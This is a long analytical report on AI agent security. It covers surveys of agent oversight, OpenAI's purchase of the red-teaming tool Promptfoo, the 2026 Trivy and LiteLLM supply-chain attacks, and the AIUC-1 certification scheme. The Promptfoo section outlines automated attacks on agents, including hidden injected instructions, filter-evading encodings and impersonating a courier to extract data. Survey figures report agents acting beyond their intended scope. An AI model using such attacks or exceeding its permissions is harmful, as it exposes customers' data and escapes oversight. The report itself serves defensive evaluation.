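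EMA's survey found that 47 percent of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. Cequence says the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. The 47 percent depends on what counts as reliable. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that it includes the 18 percent who keep their inventory by hand, which may be adequate for a company with only a few agents.

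EMA's headline figure, that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65 percent of companies, appears to include near-misses. Such actions had a measurable effect at 29 percent of companies, and 36 percent caught a near-miss before serious harm, which adds up to 65 percent.

All these surveys rely on what managers believe about their own companies, and managers can be wrong. In EMA's survey, 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 33 percent gave agents the minimum access their tasks required. Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a better test: an auditor picks a transaction at random and asks the company to reconstruct it across every system. A survey that asked companies to try this would better measure whether they can verify their agents' actions.

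The surveys also don't show whether outside products help. EMA found that only 34 percent of companies check whether an agent has permission at the moment it acts, and recommended that more do so. Cequence's product provides such checks, but Mascellino reports no comparison of how often agents caused harm at companies with and without them. According to Neely, 92 percent of the organisations in EY's survey that put AI systems through formal assurance reviews found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. That is a reason to carry out reviews, but the figures don't separate reviews by outside firms from those by a company's own staff.

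## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI, which sells models and a platform for running agents, announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up whose software attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. After a purchase like this, a company that hired an outside firm to test its agents may find that the agents' supplier now owns that firm.

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading language-model engineering at the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Existing security scanners couldn't test for prompt injection or for chatbots making unauthorized promises to customers. Webster and Michael D'Angelo launched the company in 2024 and raised $23.4 million. Its last funding round, in July 2025, valued it at $86 million, according to Futurum Group's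 *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*.

Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that 130,000 used it each month. They also said teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies, relied on it. Eight months earlier, they had put the number of such companies at more than 30 in one sentence and more than 40 in another. Part of the increase may come from looser counting, because the earlier figures covered only companies that ran Promptfoo in production.

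### How an automated attack works

A team starts by describing who uses its application and what those people may see and do. Promptfoo's *Getting started* gives the example of a travel agent whose anonymous users must not learn anything about other users or employees. The furniture shop might write that customers may see and change only their own orders, and that the agent may refund up to $200 without asking anyone.

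The team then picks plugins, each of which writes one type of attack. A prompt injection plugin might hide an instruction in a complaint about a late sofa, while a data leak plugin might try to get another customer's address. Other plugins test for tool misuse by trying to trick the agent into changing records or using functions its permissions don't cover. A team can also add its own rules, so the shop could test whether the agent promises delivery dates the warehouse can't meet.

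The team also chooses strategies, which change how an attack reaches the agent. Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists simple ones, such as encoding the text so that a filter won't recognise it, and more complex ones that spread an attack over several messages.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) explains that one language model writes the attacks, the target responds, and another model grades the response. If an attack fails, Promptfoo can use the reply to write a better one, repeating this until an attack succeeds or it reaches a set number of attempts. If the shop's agent refuses to give a customer's address to a stranger, the next message might claim to come from the courier. A scan typically starts with several hundred attacks. The report lists the weaknesses by type and severity, with suggested repairs and the exact messages that exposed each weakness.

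Grading requires information about what the agent should have done, so a vague description leads to poor grading as well as poor attacks. If the description omits the shop's $200 refund limit, the grading model can't identify a $300 refund as a failure.

Teams can run the tests every night, or whenever someone changes the agent, and block a release that does badly. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives two sample rules for ordinary quality tests. One blocks a release if any test fails, and the other if fewer than 95 percent pass. Both cause trouble when a team applies them to attacks. If the grader wrongly reports a success in a share *f* of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* attacks is

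1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With 300 attacks and a grader with a 1 percent error rate, the strict rule would block a perfectly safe agent 95 percent of the time. The looser rule would release an agent even if 15 of the 300 attacks had succeeded, and any one of those might expose customers' addresses. A team could instead block a release only for severe failures that a person has confirmed by reading the messages.

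### The deal and what has happened since

OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, the platform it had launched a month earlier for building and running agents. Automated red teaming would become "a native part" of the platform, which would also keep records of tests for customers' compliance staff. OpenAI didn't disclose the price.

OpenAI promised in its statement to continue building the open-source project. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also pledged, in a post on X, to keep the current licence and support existing customers. Webster and D'Angelo promised in their announcement to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". Neither their announcement nor OpenAI's statement says how long these promises will last.

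The deal closed quickly. On 16 March, a week after the announcement, Promptfoo wrote on its project page that it had joined OpenAI.

The promises held for at least eight months. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) found that the project was still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code, and that its latest release was on 25 October. In late November Promptfoo was still showing users how to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside an OpenAI model.

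In June OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. It also offers large companies a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming, described in OpenAI's *Red teaming*. OpenAI therefore has a reason to reserve the best features for paying customers, though Promptfoo already sold a paid version before the purchase.

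### What the change of owner does to independence

Before March, Promptfoo was organisationally and financially independent of every model maker. Now its staff work for OpenAI, which earns more when companies choose OpenAI's agents over Anthropic's or Google's. OpenAI could gain by making the tests easier for its own agents or harder for its rivals', or by letting support for rival models fall behind. Nobody has published evidence that it has done any of this.

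Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the problem is trust, since the software still works with all the main suppliers. Sacra expects companies that use only OpenAI's agents to accept the tests built into Frontier, and companies with several suppliers to prefer a tester that no model maker owns. TinyFish pointed out that OpenAI had not announced any separation between the open-source project and its own commercial platform.

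The purchase made less difference to whether the grading model is independent of the model being tested. According to TinyFish, Promptfoo's default grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, so teams that tested an OpenAI agent with the default settings were already using one OpenAI model to grade another. Teams could choose a different grader before the deal and still can. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* uses a Claude model as its example of an alternative grader.

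A biased grader would be fairly easy to catch. If 30 of 300 attacks succeed against each of two agents, but the grader misses 3 successes against the first and 9 against the second, the report will show 27 and 21, and the second agent will look safer. But the shop has the agents' answers and can ask another model, or its own staff, to grade them again.

A biased choice of attacks would be harder to catch, because the logs don't record attacks the tool never tried. The shop would have to run a second tool and compare the results. Agent Security Index lists several free ones, including garak from Nvidia, PyRIT from Microsoft and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. Nvidia and Microsoft also make money from AI, so Inspect is the most clearly independent financially.

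The purchase also affects who receives the results. If a user doesn't supply an access key, Promptfoo's servers write and grade the attacks, so they receive the description of the application, each attack and the agent's response. If the user supplies an OpenAI key, the same material goes through an OpenAI account instead. Either way, a company that tests an agent built on Claude may be giving OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, a list of the agent's weaknesses. The company can avoid most of this by using another supplier's model, or one on its own computers, to write and grade the attacks.

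### Open code, wider use and the customer's choice

Promptfoo's public code partly answers these worries, because anyone can read it and, if OpenAI neglects or distorts the project, start a rival version from a copy. But some tests run only on Promptfoo's servers, including those for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads and for access to other people's records, as do several of the more complex strategies. Until someone rebuilt it, a rival version would therefore lack the test for a malicious instruction in a customer's email, one of the shop's main risks. The paid on-premises version is an exception, since it lets customers run every test on their own premises.

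A rival version would also need people to maintain it. The Next Web counts 248 contributors to the project, and TinyFish doubts they would move as easily as the code.

A better argument for the deal is that more companies will test their agents. Many that would never install a separate tool may run one that comes with Frontier, whose early customers include Uber, Intuit and the insurer State Farm. Testing by a company with a conflict of interest is better than no testing. The danger is that companies already paying for a better test could replace it with the bundled one because it is good enough, a risk Forrester also saw in Claude Code Security.

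The customer also still chooses the tests, the grader and the pass mark. But Promptfoo advises users who are unsure which plugins to choose to keep the default set, and many will, just as most Claude Code users left the effort setting at medium after Anthropic lowered it. Whoever chooses the default plugins therefore strongly influences what companies find.

If Promptfoo reports that a customer obtained someone else's address, the shop can read the conversation and repeat the attack, so it makes no difference who owns the tool. Ownership matters when Promptfoo reports no weaknesses, because the shop then has to trust that the attacks were good ones. An insurer would have reason to discount a clean report on an OpenAI agent from an OpenAI tool. That is a problem for Webster and D'Angelo's 2025 plan, which called for every change to an AI system to end in a block or a "signed safety report".

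OpenAI uses outsiders for some of its own testing. In November it described a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

### Other testing firms with new owners

Companies that want a red-teaming vendor not owned by a larger company now have fewer choices. Agent Security Index lists six commercial platforms for red teaming agents. By 9 November 2026, larger companies had bought two of them, and a third had agreed to a sale.

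| Testing firm | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Models and agents | Going easy on OpenAI's agents |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Network security | Exaggerating flaws that Zscaler's products block |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Software for programmers and data scientists | Less obvious |
| Dreadnode (not yet closed) | CrowdStrike | Detecting intruders | Exaggerating flaws that CrowdStrike's products block |

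Sacra names SPLX among the neutral alternatives that companies with several suppliers may turn to. SPLX is neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic because its owner, Zscaler, doesn't compete with either in selling models. But Zscaler sells security products, so it may gain if customers worry more. OpenAI has the opposite incentive when it tests its own agents. Of these four deals, only Promptfoo's gave a leading model maker ownership of a tester. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor did the same with a code reviewer.

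### What a buyer can write into a contract

A customer usually can't stop a testing firm from selling itself, but it can negotiate contract terms that apply if the firm is sold. The simplest is **notice of a change of control**, which should cover a merger or a sale of the product as well as a sale of the whole company. A firm can rarely warn its customers during secret negotiations, so notice will probably come when the deal becomes public. That would have given Promptfoo's customers one week before the firm joined OpenAI, which is too little time to choose and set up another tool.

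The customer therefore also needs **a right to leave** for a period after the sale, such as six months, with a refund for the unused part of the fee. If the shop had paid $12,000 for a year and left after four months, it would get $8,000 back. Hart's argument about incomplete contracts explains why this term is useful. The shop can't list every way a new owner might make the tests worse, but it doesn't have to if it can leave for any reason.

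Leaving is only practical if customers can **export their tests**. The closure of Evals shows how much work a move can involve. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave customers 180 days' notice, and existing tests became read-only for the last 30. OpenAI (2026) told customers moving to Promptfoo to recreate each test by hand. It warned that some scores might not match and that customers should check any rebuilt grader before relying on it. A contract should therefore let customers export their tests, grading instructions and past results, including the agent's answers, in a format that other software can read.

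Promptfoo's customers are better placed than users of Evals were, because the software saves their settings and the generated attacks in text files on their own computers. But a saved attack can't adapt to the agent's replies. The contract should keep the old service running while the customer sets up the new one, so that both can test the same agent for a few weeks. Otherwise the customer won't know whether a sudden rise in failures comes from the agent or from the new tests.

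Two more terms deal with the new owner's interests. One would bar the owner from using a customer's test results for anything except providing the service, and require it to delete them when the customer leaves. The other would require the firm to give notice before it changes the grading model or the default attacks.

Testing firms have a reason to resist these terms, since a company is worth less to a buyer if all its customers can leave after the sale. A large bank may get them anyway, but a furniture shop that accepts standard terms probably won't, and someone using the free version has nothing to negotiate. The MIT licence lets free users keep using the copy of the code they already have, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep running the servers. They can protect themselves with little effort by saving every attack that has worked against their agent, since those are the tests they would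 most need to take to another tool.

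## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A tool that protects a company's agents can also give attackers a way in. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects software to hundreds of language models. They got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by the security company Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy whenever they built their software.

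### From the scanner to the gateway

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack began in late February, when someone exploited a wrong setting in the system that builds Trivy and stole a powerful credential (a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system). Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced some, but not all, of its credentials. Trend Micro (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that it didn't replace the credentials all at once, so the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

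On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool that runs Trivy automatically, so companies that had changed nothing began running the attackers' code. That code stole credentials, and the real scan then ran as usual, so users had little reason to suspect anything. Aqua Security contained the attack in about three hours, but the attackers got back in on 22 March and published two more malicious versions.

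In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain how the Trivy compromise reached the company they run, LiteLLM, which makes the gateway of the same name. The company's build system didn't specify a Trivy version and, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, always fetched the newest one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the malicious Trivy could read them even though a scanner didn't need them.

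On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. They didn't change LiteLLM's source code, so even a perfect review of that code would have found nothing wrong.

A user found the malicious code by accident when a mistake in it made their computer run out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. FutureSearch, the research company that published the user's findings, was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Soon afterwards, someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion about it, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with messages. For a few hours, users couldn't rely on LiteLLM's own channels for a warning.

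### How far the malicious releases spread

Accounts differ on how long the two releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says they were available for at least two hours. An alert from NHS Digital (2026), part of England's health service, says they were available from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, about three hours. Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the releases by 16:00, more than five hours after the first appeared.

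Quarantine came before deletion, which explains some of the difference, but LiteLLM and NHS Digital also disagree about when the quarantine began. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed the software before 16:00 may be affected, so a cautious company should use the longest period.

The number of people who downloaded the malicious releases is also uncertain. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, or about three million a day. That rate gives about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 375,000 in three hours, but many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

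A second attack on LiteLLM, in October, is a better guide to the number of downloads in March. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the malicious release in October had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. The same rate in March would give about 16,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 74,000 in three hours. These figures don't show how many companies downloaded the release, since one automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

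In August CloudSEK (2026), which sells information about security threats, announced that the March attack had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. An exposed pipeline isn't proof that anyone stole or used its credentials. Willing (2026) includes "potentially" in the article but omits it from the headline, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*. Willing also reports CloudSEK's warning that stolen credentials could leave companies exposed long after PyPI removed the software.

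### Why attackers want control tools

The attackers wanted credentials, and both Trivy and LiteLLM had access to them. LiteLLM, a gateway, needs credentials for every model and tool it connects to. Trivy, a scanner, often runs where a company keeps credentials for building and publishing its software. As Trend Micro points out, a compromised scanner has legitimate access to secrets. A security team might be alarmed if another program suddenly started reading hundreds of files, but would expect a scanner to do so.

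Suppose the furniture shop's gateway refuses any refund above $200 and holds the shop's key to its payment service. An attacker who steals that key can bypass the gateway and issue larger refunds directly through the payment service, unless that service has its own limit.

Stolen access to AI models is also valuable. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was checking which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the owners' expense.

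Gateways can also leak credentials without an attack. In March LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy customers' keys into its logs, where anyone with access could read them.

### One shared tool or a hundred separate ones

Another reason popular control tools attract attackers is that one successful attack can reach many companies. Suppose 100 companies each have their own tool, and each tool independently has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. Now suppose all 100 share one tool with the same 2 percent chance.

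| In one year | 100 separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of companies hit | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none is hit | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that 10 or more are hit | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that all 100 are hit | Practically zero | 1 in 50 |

The expected number of failures is the same either way, but with a shared tool they all happen at once. That might not matter to a single company, whose own risk is 2 percent in both cases, but it would matter to an insurer covering all 100. If each failure cost $1 million, the insurer would pay about $2 million in a typical year if the companies used separate tools. If they shared one, it would pay nothing in most years but owe $100 million about once every 50 years.

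The shop has some reason to care too, because when everyone needs emergency help in the same week, specialists are hard to find, and the shop's warehouse and payment companies may be in trouble as well. But one user's discovery can also warn everyone who shares the tool, as it did in March.

Sharing a tool would probably change the 2 percent chance of failure. A shared tool is worth more effort to attackers, but its maker can also afford better security than 100 small teams can. If sharing cut the chance to 1 percent, the expected number of failures would halve, but there would still be a 1 percent chance of losing all 100 at once.

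Shared failures can also happen without an attacker. In July, two versions of LiteLLM stopped Claude Code from reusing its stored copies of conversations when customers ran it through Amazon's Bedrock service. LiteLLM says daily spending doubled or tripled at the companies that reported the fault, although Claude's answers were still correct.

### Do in-house systems avoid the problem?

An in-house gateway may still share code with other companies' gateways, because many in-house systems use the same open-source components, including LiteLLM. Some companies may not have known they used LiteLLM, because another program, such as a framework for building agents, had installed it.

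Suppose each of the 100 in-house tools still has about a 2 percent chance of failing, but 1.5 points of that come from one open-source part they all use. The chance that all 100 fail together is then about 1.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for a shared product, so building separately removes only a quarter of that risk.

That is the worst case, because it assumes that every company installs the bad version. A company that updates once a week, at a random time, has a 0.4 percent chance of updating during a given 40-minute period and a 1.8 percent chance during a given three-hour period. For a company whose build system fetches the newest version 20 times a day at even intervals, the chances are 56 percent and 100 percent. Companies can share a part without all failing together if they don't all take updates automatically.

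Depending on fewer packages also helps. In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's service directly instead of through that package. An in-house team that needs only two models and one refund limit could write a much smaller gateway than LiteLLM, with fewer packages for attackers to compromise. A team that copies most of LiteLLM's features will probably depend on many of the same packages.

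### What limited the damage

**Specifying exact versions** protected many LiteLLM users in March. LiteLLM's official ready-made package for running the gateway did this for each of its parts, so it didn't pick up the malicious releases. But a version label alone may not be enough, since the attackers redirected Trivy's labels to their own code. Aqua Security recommends specifying a fingerprint calculated from the code, which changes whenever the code does.

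Staying on one version also means missing later security fixes. After the attack, LiteLLM told users that version 1.82.6 was safe from the malicious code. It then hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine the gateway, and version 1.83.0 fixed several flaws. One of these, a critical flaw, let people bypass the login if a customer had turned on a particular option. A company that used that option and stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from the March attack but still exposed to the login bypass.

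A middle course is to wait a few days before installing ordinary updates but install urgent repairs at once. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. It might not have been enough for Trivy, because the warning in Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) covers certain versions downloaded from Docker's site over a period of more than three days. Waiting works only if someone else installs the update first or tests it for malicious code.

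Narrow credentials would have stopped the attack from spreading from Trivy to LiteLLM. If the scanner had run in a separate environment, it couldn't have read the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff promised to separate the steps and to use credentials that expire quickly, so a thief would have less time to use them.

Replacing stolen credentials promptly might have stopped the attack at either of two points. Aqua Security could have shut the attackers out on 1 March. It published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. If LiteLLM had used those four days to replace every credential its scanner could read, the attackers probably couldn't have published anything.

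### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, began signing its releases, hired outside investigators and offered rewards for reports of flaws. Attackers got in again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October breach to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the key from public view and listed it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

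An attacker used the key on 10 October, more than four months later. The agents needed permission only to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given their system a credential belonging to the owner of all its code. This let the attacker take over far more than the agents' work, including two engineers' credentials.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week, to speed up releases, it had allowed any engineer to approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker met this two-person requirement alone, using one stolen credential to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's credential could have been used to remove the stricter rule anyway.

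LiteLLM's own system also signed the malicious release. A signature can show that software came from LiteLLM, but not that LiteLLM's staff intended to release it. Outside reviewers had examined the gateway after March, but the attackers got in with a forgotten key to a different system. Auditors who examine a product may therefore learn little about the security of the company that makes it.

### Who is better placed to respond

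Some customers who relied more on the suppliers did better. Aqua Security says the March compromise didn't affect its paid product because the company builds it separately and adopts new versions of Trivy only after a delay and a review. LiteLLM says its hosted service was unaffected in March and its private version for large customers was unaffected in October. Both companies benefit from making these claims, but Aqua's explanation is plausible, and an in-house team could copy the delay and the separation.

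Many companies don't secure their own gateways well. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The share among all installations may be lower, because careful companies are less likely to expose a gateway to the internet. Wiz also sells cloud security, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

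Outside firms have an advantage in spotting malicious releases because they can examine new software once for all their clients. Sonatype says its tool blocked the March releases within seconds, though this is the company's account of its own product. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) says that LiteLLM plans to give some customer organisations fixes for the most serious flaws before releasing them publicly, because a published fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. An in-house team running the free version might have to wait for the public release.

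The company's own staff are usually better placed than an outside firm to limit and replace credentials. They know which agent needs access to the payment service and what will stop working if they cancel a key. An outside firm would need broad access to do this, which would make it another attractive target for attackers.

How quickly a company can respond depends partly on whether anyone is on duty. The October release appeared at 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM noticed about 80 minutes later and took until 7:20 to remove every copy, partly because it had to wake the people with access. The furniture shop probably has nobody on duty at that hour either. It could pay an outside firm to watch for warnings overnight and let the firm switch off the gateway, but not read or create credentials. If the firm did so, the agent would stop answering customers until morning, when the shop's staff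 could replace the keys.

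## AIUC-1: certification and insurance for AI agents

A furniture shop that can't inspect the company supplying its agent could ask that company for a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched a certification scheme for agents in July 2025. Its standard, AIUC-1, lists what a company should do to make an agent secure, safe and reliable. AIUC tests agents, certifies those that meet the standard and arranges insurance for companies that want it.

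AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI laboratories were already retreating from voluntary safety commitments. He expects insurance for agents to become as common as cyber insurance. Other insurers' caution may increase demand for it. S&P Global cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked US regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. If the shop's ordinary policy excluded its agent's mistakes, the shop would have to bear the losses itself or buy separate insurance.

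### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the standard as it stood on 15 July, with 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test the agent against prompt injection |
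| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools beyond its authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person responsible for approving each important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

Some of these are optional, including a system that flags risky answers for human review. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so an agent that refunds customers without human approval could earn a certificate if it had other safeguards against unauthorised refunds.

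Two requirements in the July version matter most for coding agents. Under the first, an agent's maker should detect passwords and keys that users paste into a conversation, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any the agent needs. The standard suggests fetching a key only when the agent uses a tool, so that the key doesn't stay in the conversation. The second requires safeguards that "promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code". Its wording doesn't specify whether a separate company or a different model should review the code.

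The standard also calls for third-party tests at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the agent's remit and misuse of tools. Mindgard, which sells security testing, puts the number of test scenarios at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained*. It points out that many are versions of the same attack, such as the same hidden instruction in different languages. The total therefore matters less than whether the scenarios suit the agent's tools and permissions.

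### One agent, from scoping to certificate

If the software company that sells the furniture shop's agent wants a certificate, it first decides which of its agents to put forward. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, and the rest of the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that carries out AIUC-1 audits.

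AIUC's staff first compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then help the company fill any gaps. For example, if nothing stops the agent from refunding more than a customer paid, they help the company add a limit. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with its test scenarios. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard.

AIUC uses a refund agent as an example in its filing. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits and records of its actions. In a separate test, testers would try to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds or open restricted data. AIUC reviews all of this and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months.

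AIUC performs the tests, according to both its filing and the announcement by Schellman (2026), although Mindgard says the auditor does. The auditor collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report.

AIUC's help in fixing the gaps probably makes agents safer, but it also means AIUC tests fixes it helped design. Its staff may be slow to question a refund limit they recommended. To avoid this kind of conflict, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed limits on selling other services to audit clients.

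AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Mindgard found no published procedure for when a certified agent fails one. Claude Code got worse and recovered in less than seven weeks, so a similar decline could begin and end between two tests.

The shop may also change the agent's settings after certification. If the software company certified the agent with a $200 refund limit and the shop raised it to $1,000, the tests would be weak evidence of how the shop's agent behaves, and the shop would still need to test its own version. AIUC acknowledged in its filing to regulators that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up the agent properly.

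### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC accredits the auditors. Some of the auditors' descriptions could suggest otherwise, because these firms also hold accreditation from independent bodies for other work.

Schellman became the first AIUC-1 auditor on 3 February 2026. Its announcement calls the firm "accredited" in the headline but "authorized" in the text. The announcement also mentions accreditation from ANAB, an American body that assesses certification firms, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also lists accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies, all for ISO/IEC 42001. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it was a "fully accredited assessor" for AIUC-1.

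Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, and Mindgard agrees. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority. An independent accreditation body could remove a careless auditor even if that meant fewer certificates. AIUC could do the same, but it would lose some of its own business.

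Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in October to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partnership may make AIUC-1 more credible to accountants, but it is not independent accreditation.

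The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, also lets companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. This makes certified suppliers easier to find. However, the Alliance helped to develop the standard, so its support for AIUC-1 isn't independent.

### Certified companies and ElevenLabs' policy

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer support and sales, was the first company to earn a certificate, according to Mindgard. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, said on 18 November 2026 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Mindgard also lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies signing up early, but elsewhere describes their role as contributing to the standard, so neither necessarily has a certified agent.

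ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. It says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but not how many they failed. Suppose an agent passed all 417 tests in one category. If the tests were a random sample of the difficult requests it would meet, its true failure rate could still be as high as

3 / 417 = 0.7 percent,

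using the usual 95 percent standard. An agent that received 10,000 such requests a month could fail about 70 of them. Because many scenarios are versions of the same attack, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

ElevenLabs says its built-in safeguards take a customer's agent "up to 75%" of the way to certification. One customer took four weeks, with help from ElevenLabs' engineers, to certify an agent that answers questions about property. This implies that customers' agents need their own certificates, even though ElevenLabs has one.

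ElevenLabs also bought an insurance policy through the scheme, which its 11 February press release called the first of its kind (ElevenLabs, 2026). TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says the policy covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the agent). The press release gives no price, exclusions or maximum payment. It also doesn't make clear whether a customer harmed by an agent's mistake could claim directly or would have to seek compensation from ElevenLabs.

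Insurance covering AI hallucinations existed before ElevenLabs' policy, though that policy may be the first tied to AIUC-1 or written specifically for agents. In May 2025 the insurer Chaucer and Armilla, a Canadian firm that specialises in AI insurance, launched insurance for companies whose AI systems harm others. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it covered false outputs, legal costs and losses from a decline in a model's performance.

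### Would a bad certificate cost AIUC money?

AIUC's main argument for combining certification with insurance is that a certifier has a reason to reject unsafe agents if it also has to pay when the agents it certifies fail. A firm that only sells certificates keeps its fee even when a certified agent fails.

The strength of that reason depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. Suppose AIUC could earn $50,000 by certifying a weak agent that it ought to reject, and the agent's weakness raises the chance of a $5 million claim by 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and AIUC publishes no standard price. The expected cost of the weakness is 2 percent of $5 million, or $100,000.

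| What AIUC stands to lose | Expected cost to AIUC | Fee minus expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Half the claim | $50,000 | $0 |
| A tenth of the claim | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Nothing, because the company bought no insurance | $0 | $50,000 |

In general, if *s* is AIUC's share of a claim, *d* the increase in the chance of a claim, *L* the size of the claim and *F* the fee, certifying the weak agent loses money only when

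*s* × *d* × *L* > *F*.

With these numbers, insurance would give AIUC a financial reason to refuse the certificate only if AIUC bore more than half of the claim.

AIUC probably bears much less. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer but designs the insurance, sets prices and signs up customers on behalf of one, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such insurer. ElevenLabs and TBPN Digest also say other insurers provide the cover, though neither explains how AIUC shares in the losses.

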